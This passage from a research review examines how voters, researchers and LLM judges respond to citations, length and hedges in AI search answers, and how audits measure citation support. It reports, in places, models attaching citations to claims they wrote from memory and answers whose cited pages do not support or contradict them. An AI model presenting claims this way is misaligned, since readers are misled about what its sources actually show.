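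The counts of supporting and irrelevant citations also reflect how many claims an answer makes. Suppose two answers each contain ten well-supported claims, and one adds five more claims with useless links. A voter may prefer the longer answer because those five claims are interesting, or even true, without being impressed by the links. The "irrelevant" label is also loose. Gemini was told to use it only for claims "completely irrelevant" to the page, and had no label for a page on the right topic that doesn't contain the claim. When the team read some of the cases labeled irrelevant, they found tangential sources and invented connections, but also inferences that departed only subtly from the page.

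The sample is also too small to show that the two kinds of citation have equal effects. Even if all 780 conversations had a clear winner, the margin of error would be about 0.14 for each coefficient and about 0.2 for the difference between two of them. Good citations could have a considerably larger effect than useless ones without this analysis detecting it.

The null result for contradictions is even weaker. If few answers link to a page that contradicts the sentence citing it, the estimate rests on little data. Readers also have to open the page to discover the contradiction, so an effect of zero could mean that they don't mind contradictions or that they never saw them.

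The team randomised only the format of the citations. They showed some answers in the provider's own format and others in a standard one, so that visitors couldn't recognise a system by its citation format. In the first analysis the standard format had a coefficient of 0.044, equivalent to a win rate of 51%, and the later paper reports no significant effect. The number of links could still matter, since a new format is a much smaller change than five extra links. But all the larger citation effects in the dataset come from comparisons that other differences could explain.

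Voters also appear to respond to content. In one experiment on a general chat site, Gemini 2.5 Pro with search competed against the same model without search. Citations were hidden, so links could not sway the vote. The two did about equally well overall, but voters significantly preferred the version with search for factual lookups.

The votes are also noisy. Three experts looked at 100 of the contests and, leaving out ties, agreed with the user's choice 68% of the time, compared with the 50% expected from guessing. If experts and users each had an independent 80% chance of picking the better answer, they would agree that often. Such random errors usually pull coefficients towards zero, so the true preferences may be somewhat stronger than the estimates in the table. Some of the disagreement may not be error, since only the user knew what the question was for.

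For that reason, *Search Arena* treats a vote as showing which answer better fits what that user wanted, not which answer is correct. A separate test supports this. On 500 questions from SimpleQA, a set of short factual questions with known answers, ten of the systems scored between 89% and 93%, but their win rates in *Search Arena* ranged from 29% to 67%. GPT-4o mini had the lowest win rate and Gemini 2.5 Pro the highest, although GPT-4o mini answered slightly more of the SimpleQA questions correctly (91.2%). SimpleQA was too easy to separate these systems, and most visitors asked harder or more open questions. Still, a better record on simple facts does not explain why voters preferred Gemini so strongly.

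### Votes from researchers

Two datasets of votes by academics show a different pattern. Zhao and colleagues recruited 102 researchers, each with at least two peer-reviewed publications, and trained them for an hour. The researchers asked questions about scientific literature on SciArena and compared two answers with citations. SciArena removes some differences in style before the vote by prompting the models to write plain text without bullets or bold, then using a language model to tidy the formatting. Both answers also draw on the same 30 passages from papers, so neither system can win by searching better.

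In this setting, the number of citations had a coefficient of only 0.039, compared with 0.141 for length. The researchers who voted also seemed to care what the citations said. Supporting citations had a coefficient of 0.155, while irrelevant or contradicting ones, which Zhao and colleagues grouped together, had a coefficient of −0.154.

Hou, Daumé and colleagues (August 2026) reanalysed 12,249 of the SciArena votes in *On the Role of Citations in Preference Data*, using only pairs with a clear winner and at least one citation in each answer. They also analysed 169 comparisons from ResearchQA, where annotators with PhD-level training judged answers to questions from survey articles. In both datasets the judges could open the cited sources.

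Hou and colleagues separated the number of citations from their diversity, which they measured by entropy. Entropy is high when an answer spreads its citations evenly over many sources. Eight citations have an entropy of 3 if each is to a different paper and 1 if they are split evenly between two papers. Hou and colleagues also controlled for length and for how much of an answer's content was missing from the other answer. They estimated the missing content by using a language model to compare the meanings of words.

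They fitted a mixed-effects extension of the Bradley–Terry model. In the ordinary version with style control, an extra citation has the same effect in every contest. The mixed-effects model estimates an average effect but lets it vary between pairs of systems, academic subjects and types of question. It can also give a system different scores on, for example, engineering and medical questions. A few unusual systems or subjects are therefore less likely to produce a result that looks general.

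Each effect below is the percentage-point change in an answer's chance of winning when its lead on a feature grows by one standard deviation. The ranges are 95% confidence intervals.

| Feature | SciArena (12,249 votes) | ResearchQA (169 votes) |
|---|---|---|
| Diversity of citations | +1.8 (0.1 to 3.5) | +11.7 (5.3 to 18.0) |
| Number of citations | −3.5 (−5.3 to −1.8) | −6.5 (−12.9 to −0.1) |
| Length | −1.2 (−3.4 to 1.0) | +21.4 (13.9 to 29.0) |
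| Content missing from the other answer | +4.2 (1.0 to 7.4) | −0.2 (−8.7 to 8.2) |

In both datasets, people preferred fewer but more diverse citations. The age of the cited papers made no significant difference on SciArena. In ResearchQA, people also marked answers down by 10.1 points for each standard deviation of mismatch between the numbers in the text and the reference list.

The SciArena results are small but more reliable than the ResearchQA results. Two of the ResearchQA intervals for citations are very wide, and one almost reaches zero. Also, every ResearchQA comparison is between GPT-4.1 mini and Gemini 2.5 Flash, but the equation for human votes has no term for which model wrote the answer. If one model wrote better answers that were also longer and had more varied citations, the estimated effects of length and citation diversity would include that difference in quality. This could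 account for part of the large 21.4-point estimate for length.

### How LLM judges weighed citations

Hou and colleagues gave the same pairs to four language models to judge. Llama 3.3, Gemma 3 and Qwen3 are general-purpose models, while Skywork-Critic was trained specifically for judging. The models saw each pair in both orders but could not open the sources. Their results on SciArena are below, in the same units as before ("n.s." means not statistically significant).

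| Feature | People | Llama | Gemma | Qwen | Skywork |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Diversity of citations | +1.8 | +7.5 | +5.2 | +6.2 | +7.0 |
| Number of citations | −3.5 | −2.1 | +1.4 (n.s.) | −0.4 (n.s.) | −12.8 |
| Length | −1.2 (n.s.) | +10.1 | +11.1 | +9.4 | 0.0 (n.s.) |
| Content missing from the other answer | +4.2 | +11.3 | +13.5 | +18.0 | +9.2 |

All four judges rewarded diversity about three to four times as strongly as people did, but they differed widely on the number of citations. Skywork penalised heavily cited answers far more than the researchers did, while Gemma did not penalise them at all. The three general-purpose models also favoured longer answers, which the researchers did not.

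Hou and colleagues told the judge models to ignore length, but this hardly helped: each model kept at least 97% of its verdicts. The judges may be unable to follow the instruction, or they may have been responding to something that accompanies length and that the content measure misses.

On ResearchQA, none of the judges significantly penalised a mismatch between the text and the reference list, although people did. Hou and colleagues then damaged the reference list of one answer in each pair without changing its text. Scrambling the words in the titles or giving the papers wrong years lowered the judges' preference for the answer by 6 to 20 points. Swapping the web addresses, so that each title had another paper's link, would most frustrate a reader who tried to check a claim, but it lowered the preference by only 2 to 4 points, and the drop was significant for just two judges.

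The judges also reacted oddly to dates. Wrong years in the past hurt an answer more than years in the future, even though a future publication date is obviously impossible. Hou and colleagues leave open whether the judges respond to the validity of citations, and this result suggests that the judges often respond to something else.

These four are older models with public weights, and stronger ones may do better. In an earlier test by Zhao and colleagues on SciArena votes, the best model, OpenAI's o3, agreed with the researchers' votes 65.1% of the time. A second human expert agreed with the original vote 82% of the time.

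### Why the two groups seem to disagree

The public appears to like more citations and researchers fewer, partly because the two studies measure different things. Hou and colleagues hold diversity fixed when they estimate the effect of the number of citations. Among answers with equally diverse citations, an answer with more of them mostly cites the same papers again, so the negative effect may be a dislike of repetition, such as the same reference after every sentence. *Search Arena* doesn't separate repeated links from new sources.

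Adding a new source usually raises both the number of citations and their diversity. If both rise by one standard deviation, the ResearchQA figures imply a gain of about 5 points, close to the 5-point gain for one unit of citations in *Search Arena*. The SciArena figures imply a loss of about 2 points, so the disagreement with *Search Arena* remains.

The choice of controls matters. Zhao and colleagues found that the number of citations had a slightly positive effect on SciArena, while Hou and colleagues found a negative effect using votes from the same site. Expertise and access to sources can't explain the difference, because the voters came from the same group. The two teams used different subsets of the votes, but the more likely reason is that Hou and colleagues also controlled for diversity and content. Length helped answers in the original analysis but had no clear effect in the later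 one, which included a separate term for content. At least on SciArena, voters who seemed to prefer long answers may have preferred their content.

The shared pool of passages probably explains more. On SciArena, both systems write from the same 30 extracts, so a longer list of citations doesn't indicate a better search. In *Search Arena*, each system runs its own search, and one that cites more may well have found more, so visitors who prefer its answers could be choosing the better research.

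Question type is a less convincing explanation. About 80% of the questions on SciArena ask for an explanation of a concept, the state of the art, or the challenges in a field. Most of these resemble the analysis prompts in *Search Arena*, where the number of citations had its largest positive effect. If question type were decisive, researchers should have liked extra citations more than the public did.

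Expertise is the most natural explanation for the other disagreement, over irrelevant citations. A chemist may see from a paper's title that it can't support a claim about chemistry, while someone asking about an unfamiliar subject has to open the link. *Search Arena*'s users could open links too, but trained researchers judging answers in their own field are more likely to do so. The comparison is imperfect because the two teams used different models and different categories to label support. Only randomised experiments that change only the citations can show how much each group responds to the links themselves.

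The systems in all these votes are also now old. By 29 January 2026, *Search Arena* had 183,043 votes on 19 models, more than 14 times as many as in the published analysis. Two Google models and one from OpenAI led the ranking within six points of each other, effectively a tie. The leaderboard has scores but no coefficients for length or citations, so it can't show whether users still favour long answers with many links. They might not if most systems now provide both. LMArena has released its leaderboard code, including the code for style control, so anyone with access to the newer votes could repeat the analysis.

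### What style control cannot do

Style control removes the effect of everything that correlates with a feature, including useful content. Suppose system A answers questions like the one about Pluto with both the date and the reason, while system B gives only the date. A's answers are one unit longer, and A wins 65% of the votes. With *Search Arena*'s coefficient of 0.334, the adjustment reduces A's expected win rate to 57%, removing about half of its lead even though users had asked for the reason.

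LMSYS acknowledged this risk in 2024, giving the example of a reasoning question, where a step-by-step explanation makes an answer both longer and better. They hoped to run randomised trials to find out how much of the apparent effect of length was due to length itself. Counting the useful facts in each answer would also help, and other researchers have since done this for *Search Arena*.

A single coefficient can also be wrong for particular kinds of questions. The overall coefficient is 0.334, but the coefficient for factual lookups is 0.156, so an evaluator who applies the overall one to lookups subtracts more than twice as much as the data justify. If a product mostly handles one kind of question, the evaluator should estimate the effect on that kind.

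The opposite risk is that the equation leaves some style in, because style control adjusts only for the features someone thought to measure. LMArena later added emojis and tone, after noticing that newer models seemed more emotional. Very positive answers beat neutral ones 64% of the time, and Grok-3 and an experimental version of Llama 4 Maverick dropped in the ranking after the adjustment. Scale AI's *SEAL Showdown Tech Report* (2025) describes a rival leaderboard that also adjusts for loading time. A system could still gain votes through a confident tone or a well-placed summary, and the equation would count these as part of the system's underlying quality.

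In *Search Arena*, controlling for length, number of citations and source types together brought the systems' scores closer, especially within the same family of models. Much of the original ranking may have reflected presentation. Alternatively, the better systems may have written longer answers because they had found more information to report, in which case the adjustment removed credit they deserved. Both explanations fit the scores, so an evaluator should publish the ranking with and without style control, and read some of the answers if the two rankings differ greatly.

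No version of the equation contains information about truth, either. If voters can't tell that the answer about Pluto's minimum size is false, their votes don't reflect the error, and no adjustment can recover it. Adjusting for the false answer's bullets and five links removes the advantage of its presentation, but at best this leaves it tied with the correct answer.

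## Whether readers notice errors in well-presented answers

A vote counts against a false answer only if the voter notices the error. To find out how often that happens, researchers have changed one feature of an answer, such as its links, and randomly assigned readers to the different versions. If the groups react differently, the feature is the cause. Public votes on ordinary answers can't establish this. Some of these experiments measure how much readers say they trust an answer, while others measure whether readers end up with the right answer themselves. The difference matters because a reader can become more suspicious without getting better at telling true answers from false ones.

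### What links do to trust

The largest experiment is in *Human Trust in AI Search* (Li and Aral, 2025). In spring 2024, Li and Aral showed 4,927 American adults the answers that Google's AI Overviews had given to nine questions, on topics such as gun control, vaccines and inflation. Everyone read the same text, but one group saw it on its own and other groups saw it with clickable links, coloured highlighting, feedback from other users or an explanation of the technology. Participants rated each answer from 1 to 7 for accuracy, believability, bias, completeness and trustworthiness, and Li and Aral averaged the five ratings (with bias reversed) into a trust score.

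Links raised trust by 0.091 points. The effect is probably real, since a difference that large arose only 3% of the time when Li and Aral randomly reshuffled the group assignments. But it is small, less than a tenth of the typical spread between ratings. A line giving the percentage of users who had found such answers helpful had a larger effect. Trust was 0.213 points lower when the percentage was between 5 and 35% than when it was between 65 and 95%, although the percentages were random numbers.

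To test whether link quality mattered, Li and Aral replaced one link in some of the answers. The replacement was broken in five questions and led to an irrelevant page in two. Answers with a bad link scored only 0.021 points lower, a difference well within chance. This result mostly concerns broken links. The estimate for irrelevant pages is based on just two questions, and its margin of error is at least 0.13 points, which is more than the whole effect of having links.

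This comparison excludes the other two questions because Google's own links for them were already faulty. The answer about fighting inflation included higher government spending and lower taxes, which are remedies for deflation, and cited an article called "7 Ways Governments Fight Deflation". Adding the links still significantly raised people's trust in this answer.

In *Citations and Trust in LLM Generated Answers*, Ding, Facciani and colleagues (2025) had 303 participants each ask ChatGPT ten questions of their own and rate their trust in each answer from 1 to 10. The answers came with zero, one or five citations, depending on the participant's group. The citations were Google's top results for the text of the answer, so they were usually relevant but were not the model's sources. For some participants, the team replaced them with pages it had found for other people's questions.

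In the experiment by Ding and colleagues, average trust was 7.73 without citations, 8.10 with one and 8.17 with five. The difference between one and five citations could easily be due to chance. Voters in *Search Arena* favoured answers with more citations, but unlike the participants in the experiment, they could compare two answers side by side.

In a study by Ding and colleagues, relevant citations raised trust by 0.394 points over no citations, and random citations scored 0.268 points below relevant ones. Random citations therefore scored only about 0.13 points above none, a difference that could easily be chance given how widely the ratings varied. Ding and colleagues nevertheless write that citations increased trust even when they were random.

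The analysis also treats about 3,000 ratings as independent, although each person gave ten. If ratings from the same person have a correlation of 0.3, the true margins of error are nearly twice the reported ones. With that correction, the benefit of relevant citations would still be statistically significant, but the penalty for random ones would not.

Even if the penalty is real, it doesn't contradict Li and Aral's result, because readers could plausibly notice when every link is off topic but miss a single bad one. People in the random condition saw only unrelated citations in all ten answers, and could see each web address by hovering over the citation. They had also chosen the questions, so they may have cared more about the answers or known more about the subject. Li and Aral's participants saw one bad link among good ones in three of seven answers, and a broken link looks normal until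 someone clicks it.

Neither team systematically tested a more ordinary fault, a working link to a page that is on the right subject but doesn't support the sentence citing it. For example, one answer that Li and Aral set aside said a vaccine booster was recommended for people aged 19 to 26, but the linked article gave a much wider age range. Such errors should be harder for readers to spot than broken links, because readers have to compare the page with the answer.

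### Why checking goes with distrust

People rarely look at the sources. Ding and colleagues recorded a check for 193 of 1,976 answers with citations (9.77%), but they counted a check whenever the mouse passed over a citation, so some were probably accidents. Of the people who saw five citations, 58% checked at least once, compared with 25% of those who saw one, but five citation numbers in a row are also easier to touch by mistake. In Li and Aral's experiment, adding links produced only about one extra click for every three answers, so most answers probably got no click on a link.

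People gave lower trust ratings to the answers they checked. Ding and colleagues take this as support for the philosopher Annette Baier's idea that trusting someone partly means not monitoring them. On this view, people check because they already distrust the answer. But checking could also cause the distrust, especially when the citation is unrelated. A third factor could also cause both, since someone who asks a difficult question or is sceptical by temperament may check more and trust less.

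The data can't separate these explanations because participants chose when to check. Ding and colleagues found that people who checked a random citation didn't rate later answers any lower. This suggests that a bad citation doesn't do lasting damage to trust in the system, but it doesn't show how the check affected trust in that one answer. An experimenter could settle the question by asking a randomly chosen half of participants to open the links before rating.

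### Hedges and better-calibrated trust

Trust is well calibrated when people accept correct answers and reject wrong ones. A warning that makes people doubt every answer equally lowers trust without improving calibration. To tell whether a warning improves calibration or only lowers trust, a researcher has to know which answers are wrong and compare how often people accept correct and wrong answers.

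In *I'm Not Sure, But* (2024), Kim, Liao and colleagues asked 404 people eight yes-or-no medical questions. Participants could use any resources. Three groups also saw an answer to each question, collected from Microsoft's Copilot in Bing, and half of these answers were wrong. One group saw the answers without hedges. In the other two, half the answers opened with a hedge, either in the first person ("I'm not sure, but it seems to me...") or impersonally ("It's not clear, but it seems like..."). The hedges were placed at random, so they gave no clue about which answers were wrong.

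Compared with no hedges, first-person hedges reduced agreement with the system from 80.9% to 74.8% and raised participants' accuracy from 63.9% to 72.8%. Impersonal hedges had smaller effects, which could be due to chance. People who saw no AI answers did at least as well as any other group, with 74.2% correct, and took less time than people who saw AI answers without hedges.

The next table shows how often people's final answers matched the system's when the system was right and when it was wrong. For people without AI, it shows how often their answers would have matched the system's by coincidence.

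| What people saw | Agreed when AI was right | Agreed when AI was wrong | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| No hedges | 88.5% | 67.0% | 21.5 |
| First-person group, answers without a hedge | 92.2% | 56.4% | 35.8 |
| First-person group, answers with a hedge | 89.2% | 48.0% | 41.2 |
| Impersonal group, answers without a hedge | 94.8% | 67.2% | 27.6 |
| Impersonal group, answers with a hedge | 83.1% | 52.0% | 31.1 |
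| No AI | 77.9% | 35.3% | 42.6 |

A larger gap means better calibration. The first-person hedges roughly doubled the gap, from 21.5 points to 41.2, even though they were uninformative. They probably worked by prompting people to search the internet themselves, which gave them a chance of finding out which answers were wrong. In the first-person group, people reported relying on their own internet search for 34.1% of the answers with a hedge and 23.0% of the others.

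The benefit of hedging depends on how often the system is wrong. First-person hedges lowered people's accuracy by 3.0 points when the answer was right and raised it by 8.4 points when the answer was wrong. Adding them at random therefore helps only if the system is wrong more than about 26% of the time. For impersonal hedges, the threshold is about 43%. These are rough figures from an exploratory analysis, but they suggest that a fairly accurate system should hedge only where it is more likely to be wrong.

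Kim and colleagues conclude that first-person hedges work better than impersonal ones. The evidence for this is mixed, since the two hedged groups didn't differ significantly in accuracy or agreement. When the researchers compared answers with and without a hedge within each group, the impersonal wording reduced agreement more (by 13.8 points, compared with 6.1). The first-person wording made people significantly less willing to use the system again, so a developer trying to maximise user satisfaction may be tempted to remove it.

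Readers may catch more errors when a warning points to them. Spatharioti, Rothschild and colleagues (2025), in *Effects of LLM-based Search on Decision Making*, asked 120 people to choose the better of two cars for a delivery business by comparing cargo space with length. All of them used a search tool built on GPT-3, which tended to give a wrong measurement in the last of three tasks. In that task, 26% of people chose the right car when the tool highlighted nothing, 53% when it marked doubtful numbers in red, and 58% when it also marked reliable numbers in green. People's ratings of the tool's reliability did not change significantly with highlighting.

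The study's design made errors unusually easy to notice. The researchers had given the model the correct measurements for everything except the first query of the last task, so the red marks mostly fell on real errors, and users who asked again got accurate figures. In ordinary use, a model can give a wrong answer with high confidence and may repeat it when the user asks again.

Li and Aral also tested highlighting and report that it lowered trust whether it showed high or low confidence, but their numbers support a narrower conclusion. Highlighting lowered trust by 0.157 points on average, and answers with only orange (low-confidence) marks scored 0.338 points below answers with both orange and green (high-confidence) marks. If people saw the two versions about equally often, orange marks alone lowered trust by about 0.33 points, and orange and green together left it almost unchanged. Nobody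 saw green marks alone, so the experiment can't show how they affect trust by themselves.

The lower trust may also have been justified. Li and Aral put the orange marks on claims for which they had found conflicting evidence online. They asked only about trust in the whole answer, so we don't know whether readers came to doubt the right sentences.

### Errors in plain sight

In a 2023 study by Kabir and colleagues, programmers overlooked the errors in ChatGPT's answers to questions from the help site Stack Overflow 39% of the time. That version of ChatGPT is obsolete, but later experiments with other kinds of questions also found that people miss many errors.

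In an earlier experiment with the car task, Spatharioti and colleagues gave 90 people either a conventional search engine or a tool built on GPT-3.5. On four easy comparisons, both groups chose correctly more than 90% of the time, and the AI group took about half as long. On the fifth comparison, the tool tended to report one car's cargo space with the seats up instead of down, and accuracy was 47% with the tool, compared with 93% with the search engine. Nobody who received a wrong answer from the tool asked again to check it. The two groups rated the reliability of their results about equally, and the AI group was happier with the experience (4.41 out of 5, compared with 3.10).

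These people had no sources to check. In *Catch Me if You Search*, Nahar, Lee and colleagues (2025) tested what happens when the evidence is on the same page as the answer. For each of 54 questions, they had three models write a true answer, a slightly wrong one and a very wrong one. One question was what happens if you swallow gum. The slightly wrong answer was that gum often blocks the intestines and requires medical attention, and the very wrong one was that it can wrap itself around your organs and tickle them until you laugh uncontrollably.

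Each of 560 crowd workers rated the accuracy of nine answers from 1 to 5. A third of them saw only the answers, a third also saw Google's top three results, and the rest had to run a search themselves. About nine in ten sets of results contained a correct answer.

| Type of answer | No search results | Results shown | Own search |
|---|---|---|---|
| True | 3.98 | 3.99 | 4.16 |
| Slightly wrong | 3.66 | 3.37 | 3.42 |
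| Very wrong | 3.01 | 2.65 | 2.63 |

Seeing search results roughly doubled the gap between people's ratings of true and slightly wrong answers, from 0.32 points to 0.62, and letting people search for themselves widened it to 0.74. But people with this evidence still rated slightly wrong answers above the midpoint of 3. Without it, people rated very wrong answers almost exactly at the midpoint. People who said they enjoy thinking hard rated the very wrong answers lower, but they were no better at spotting the slightly wrong ones.

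People who saw search results or ran searches gave the AI a lower overall rating (about 3.3 out of 5) than people who saw no results (3.55). Nahar and colleagues suggest that the evidence exposed the model's mistakes, though the extra reading may also have annoyed people. Either way, a system that makes its errors easier to find could rank lower on user ratings.

The explanation in an answer can also mislead people. *Fostering Appropriate Reliance on Large Language Models* (Kim, Vaughan and colleagues, 2025) describes another experiment led by Sunnie Kim, in which 308 people answered eight difficult factual questions with two possible answers each. Participants saw responses from Theta, a fictional AI that was wrong half the time. Some responses gave only the answer, while others added a paragraph of explanation, three links or both.

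| Response | Agreed when AI was right | Agreed when AI was wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Answer only | 67.2% | 78.2% |
| With explanation | 78.2% | 82.8% |
| With sources | 73.4% | 68.2% |
| With both | 79.9% | 76.9% |

In the first two rows, people agreed more with wrong answers than with right ones because the researchers had picked questions that most people get wrong. An explanation increased agreement with both kinds of answer. Sources improved calibration by increasing agreement with right answers and reducing it with wrong ones. Adding an explanation to the sources undid most of the reduction in agreement with wrong answers.

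Participants also rated how well each response justified its answer. When responses had an explanation but no sources, participants gave right answers 5.52 out of 7 and wrong ones 5.51, so these ratings are no use as a measure of accuracy. When responses also had sources, the ratings were 5.99 for right answers and 5.44 for wrong ones, so participants could tell the difference to some extent.

Three of the twelve wrong explanations contradicted their own answers. One said that more than two thirds of South America's population lives in Brazil, then gave the populations as about 213 million for Brazil and 430 million for the continent, which is about half. People agreed with these three answers 69.7% of the time, compared with 83.3% for the wrong answers whose explanations were consistent. The contradictions were not introduced deliberately, so the questions may have differed in other ways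 too.

The sources in this experiment were all real and relevant, so the benefit may not carry over to systems with bad links. Of the 308 people, 189 never opened a source. When the AI was wrong, people who clicked a source answered correctly 37.0% of the time, compared with 24.2% for people who had sources but didn't click. The people who clicked may have been more careful to begin with. Even they answered incorrectly in almost two thirds of these cases, so a recorded click is poor evidence that someone has verified an answer.

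### When a lay vote is evidence of accuracy

A simple model shows how many voters have to notice an error before it affects the result. Suppose a share d of voters notice the error and choose the correct answer. The others choose by style, and a share s of them happen to pick the correct answer. The correct answer then wins with probability

P = d + (1 − d) × s

The false answer about Pluto's minimum size has crisp bullets and five links, while the correct answer is two sentences. If style alone would give the correct answer a share s = 40% of the votes, and a share d = 10% of voters notice the error, the correct answer gets 0.10 + 0.90 × 0.40 = 46% and still loses. For the correct answer to win a majority, d has to exceed (0.5 − s) / (1 − s), which is about 17% here. If style affects votes as strongly as the preference for markdown over plain text that Leviathan and colleagues measured,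 42% of voters would have to notice the error.

The model overstates how well voters judge accuracy, because it assumes that nobody mistakes a true statement for an error. The experiments may also overstate how well readers notice errors. In several of them, half or more of the answers were wrong, and Li and Aral warned their participants that some information might be fictitious. Someone using a good search system encounters errors less often and has less reason to look for them. But a person with a real medical question may be more careful than a crowd worker paid a few dollars.

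A lay vote can count as evidence of accuracy when most voters can recognise the error or have checked the claims. A Pluto enthusiast may spot a false explanation about Pluto at once, and a person who asks about their own town may know that a restaurant has closed. For most other questions, a vote between two fluent answers mainly shows which one people liked. Developers who train on such votes may reward the errors that voters missed.

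Evaluators who want raters to judge accuracy need to give them sources, preferably the relevant passage instead of just a link. In the experiment by Nahar and colleagues, search results on the page helped people catch errors, but in the other experiments people mostly didn't open links. The sources must also be independent of the answer. If a system cites an outdated page, such as the draft that kept Pluto as a planet, a rater who reads only that page will approve the error.

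Raters also need time. In the experiment with Theta, people took 2.11 minutes per question when they opened a source and 1.08 minutes when they didn't. Raters may use the time better if they research the question before they see any answer. People without AI in the hedging experiment and people with a conventional search engine in the car task worked this way, and both groups were much more accurate than people who had seen a wrong AI answer. In the car task, this took 3.4 minutes per question instead of 1.6, which would add about 36p per question if raters earn £12 an hour.

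Expertise matters when the sources are hard to interpret. On a medical or legal question, a lay rater with the right page open may still miss the exception that makes the answer wrong. The researchers' votes on SciArena suggest that expertise helps, but none of these experiments compared experts with lay people on the same errors, so they don't measure how much it helps.

Evaluators shouldn't rely on raters to report whether they checked the sources. In the hedging experiment, people said they had based their answer on reading the linked sources in 64 to 72% of cases, but the researchers recorded a click in only 31 to 35%. Some participants apparently counted reading the link titles as reading the sources. The researchers had already discarded 252 of 656 completed responses for poor quality, so a less carefully screened group would probably do worse.

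The most direct safeguard is to test the raters with known errors. An evaluator can take correct answers, change one fact in a copy of each, and mix these pairs in with the rest. The altered version should sometimes have the better layout, so that raters can't succeed by following style. About 100 judgements, ideally from many different raters, are enough to estimate, to within roughly ten percentage points, how often they choose the correct version. If they choose it 90% of the time, their votes on similar questions are some evidence of accuracy. At 55%, the evaluator should treat their votes as a measure of preference and have someone else check the facts.

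## Measuring accuracy and grounding, and comparing the scores with votes

When raters can't spot errors, someone has to check each claim in the answer against the cited pages to measure grounding, and against independent evidence to measure accuracy. Researchers have checked hundreds of thousands of claims, mostly using language models. A few have also compared the results with what people preferred.

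### The procedure

1. **Split the answer into claims.** Each claim should state one fact and make sense on its own, so "It fails the third condition" becomes "Pluto fails the third condition of the 2006 definition". Leave out questions to the user and remarks about the system itself.
2. **Pair each claim with its citations.** Keep the claims that have none, because they count against the answer.
3. **Fetch the cited pages.** Do this as soon as the system answers, and save a copy.
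4. **Label each pair.** The page supports the claim, contradicts it or is irrelevant to it. A label for partial support is also useful.
5. **Check the truth separately.** Look for evidence that the answer didn't cite, such as an official record or an expert's answer key, and mark the claim true, false or unresolved.

Two scores summarise the grounding labels. **Citation recall** is the share of an answer's statements that their citations fully support. **Citation precision** is the share of its citations that support the statement they are attached to. Both measures come from *Evaluating Verifiability in Generative Search Engines* (Liu, Zhang and Liang, 2023). Recall falls when a system leaves claims without good citations. Citing a very large number of pages after each sentence would probably give high recall, but precision would be very low because most of the citations would be irrelevant.

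Suppose a system answers the Pluto question in eight sentences with ten citations.

| Sentence | Citations that support it | Grounded? | True? |
|---|---|---|---|
| The IAU adopted a definition of a planet on 24 August 2006. | 2 of 2 | Yes | Yes |
| A planet must orbit the Sun, be nearly round and have cleared its neighbourhood. | 1 of 1 | Yes | Yes |
| Pluto does not meet the last condition. | 1 of 2 | Yes | Yes |
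| A further resolution made Pluto the prototype of a new class of objects. | 1 of 1 | Yes | Yes |
| The vote took place in Vienna. | 1 of 1 (a careless blog) | Yes | No |
| NASA's administrator wants Pluto reinstated. | 1 of 1 | Yes | Yes |
| The astronomer Mike Brown opposes a reversal. | 0 of 1 | No | Yes |
| Pluto fell below a new minimum size. | 0 of 1 | No | No |

Citations support six of the eight sentences, so recall is 75%. Seven of the ten citations support their sentence, so precision is 70%. Six of the eight sentences are true, so accuracy is also 75%, but these are not the same six sentences that the citations support. The sentence about Brown is true, although the page it cites doesn't mention him. The sentence about Vienna is false (the IAU met in Prague), and the blog it cites makes the same mistake.

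Precision is easy to inflate. Deleting the bad links from the last two sentences would raise precision to 88% without making the answer any better grounded, so evaluators should always report recall as well.

Some sentences need more than one page to support them. For example, a sentence might claim that cycling is good for the heart and lowers cholesterol, and cite one page for each claim. Liu, Zhang and Liang count both citations as supporting, because the two pages together fully support the sentence and neither does alone.

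They also expect a citation for every statement about the outside world, even "The Pope is Catholic", since what is obvious to one reader may not be to another. This rule is simple to apply, but it gives every statement equal weight. In an example from Wallat and colleagues, a user asks how long a character called Gabby is in a coma in *The Choice*. The answer attaches citations to the word "novel" and to the title, but none to "three months", the fact the user asked for. Correct citations for the first two would raise precision without helping the user. An evaluator can avoid this by marking the claims that answer the question and reporting their support separately.

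### Whether the model used the page it cites

Models sometimes write a claim from memory and then find a page to cite for it. If the page happens to support the claim, Wallat and colleagues call the citation correct but unfaithful. A citation is faithful only if the page also influenced the model to make the claim.

They propose two tests. If someone changes the relevant fact on the cited page, the model should change its answer or get the answer from somewhere else. If someone adds an irrelevant page, the citations for an unchanged answer should stay the same. Command R+ often failed the second test in their experiment with names pasted into unrelated documents. *Can Large Language Models Review the Scientific Literature?* (2026) describes a similar later finding by van Dort and Heuss, who looked inside a model that answers from retrieved text. They found that whether the model attached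 a citation was separable from whether the cited passage was the source of the statement.

Support is enough for a reader who wants to verify one claim. Reliance matters more to a developer, because a model that writes from memory may keep repeating an old fact after every page about it has been corrected. Outside auditors can rarely test for reliance because they can't edit the pages a commercial system retrieves. The audits below measure only support.

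### What audits have found

Liu, Zhang and Liang ran the first large audit in early 2023. They put 1,450 queries to each of four systems (Bing Chat, NeevaAI, Perplexity and YouChat) and had 34 trained annotators judge the results. Citation recall averaged 51.5% and citation precision 74.5%. Recall was much higher for Google queries that a Wikipedia paragraph could answer with a short phrase (65.9%) than for essay questions from an Oxford entrance exam (44.3%). These systems are now obsolete, so the figures are mainly of historical interest.

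In a much larger audit, *Measuring Google AI Overviews*, Xu, Iqbal and Montgomery (2026) ran 55,393 trending searches between 13 March and 21 April 2026, and 7,583 of them produced an overview. They used Grok 4.1 Fast to extract 98,020 claims and compare each one with the full text of the pages its overview cited.

| Result | Share of claims | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Clear support | 84.6% | Ryan Coogler won his first Oscar for the screenplay of *Sinners*, as a cited page confirms. |
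| Vague support | 4.4% | The 2026 Oscars will end around 10:30 p.m., a time the page gives for the 2025 ceremony. |
| Conflicting sources | 1.4% | The film *Good Grief* is from 2024, but one cited page dates it to 2023. |
| Contradiction | 2.7% | Artemis II orbits the Moon, but the page says it will only loop around it. |
| No mention | 7.0% | Coachella tickets are on sale at AXS, which none of the cited pages names. |

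The last three rows make up 11.0% of claims. An overview contains about 13 claims on average, so a larger share of overviews, 58%, had at least one unsupported claim. If unsupported claims were spread at random, about 78% of overviews would have at least one, so these claims cluster in some overviews. In 2.7% of overviews, more than half the claims lacked support.

Other audits of the same product give much worse figures. Oumi, a company that sells tools for building AI models, tested AI Overviews for the *New York Times* on the short factual questions in SimpleQA. It found that cited sources supported 67% of claims in early 2026. For *Does the Citation Matter?* (2026), Agnoli, Barna and colleagues collected overviews for 3,611 health questions between 16 and 18 September 2026. They estimate that a cited page supported 56.7% of the statements with a citation. Of all statements, 20.8% were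 factual claims without a citation.

| Audit of AI Overviews | Questions | Text compared with each claim | Supported |
|---|---|---|---|
| Xu and colleagues | Trending searches | Full text of all pages the overview cites | 89.0% |
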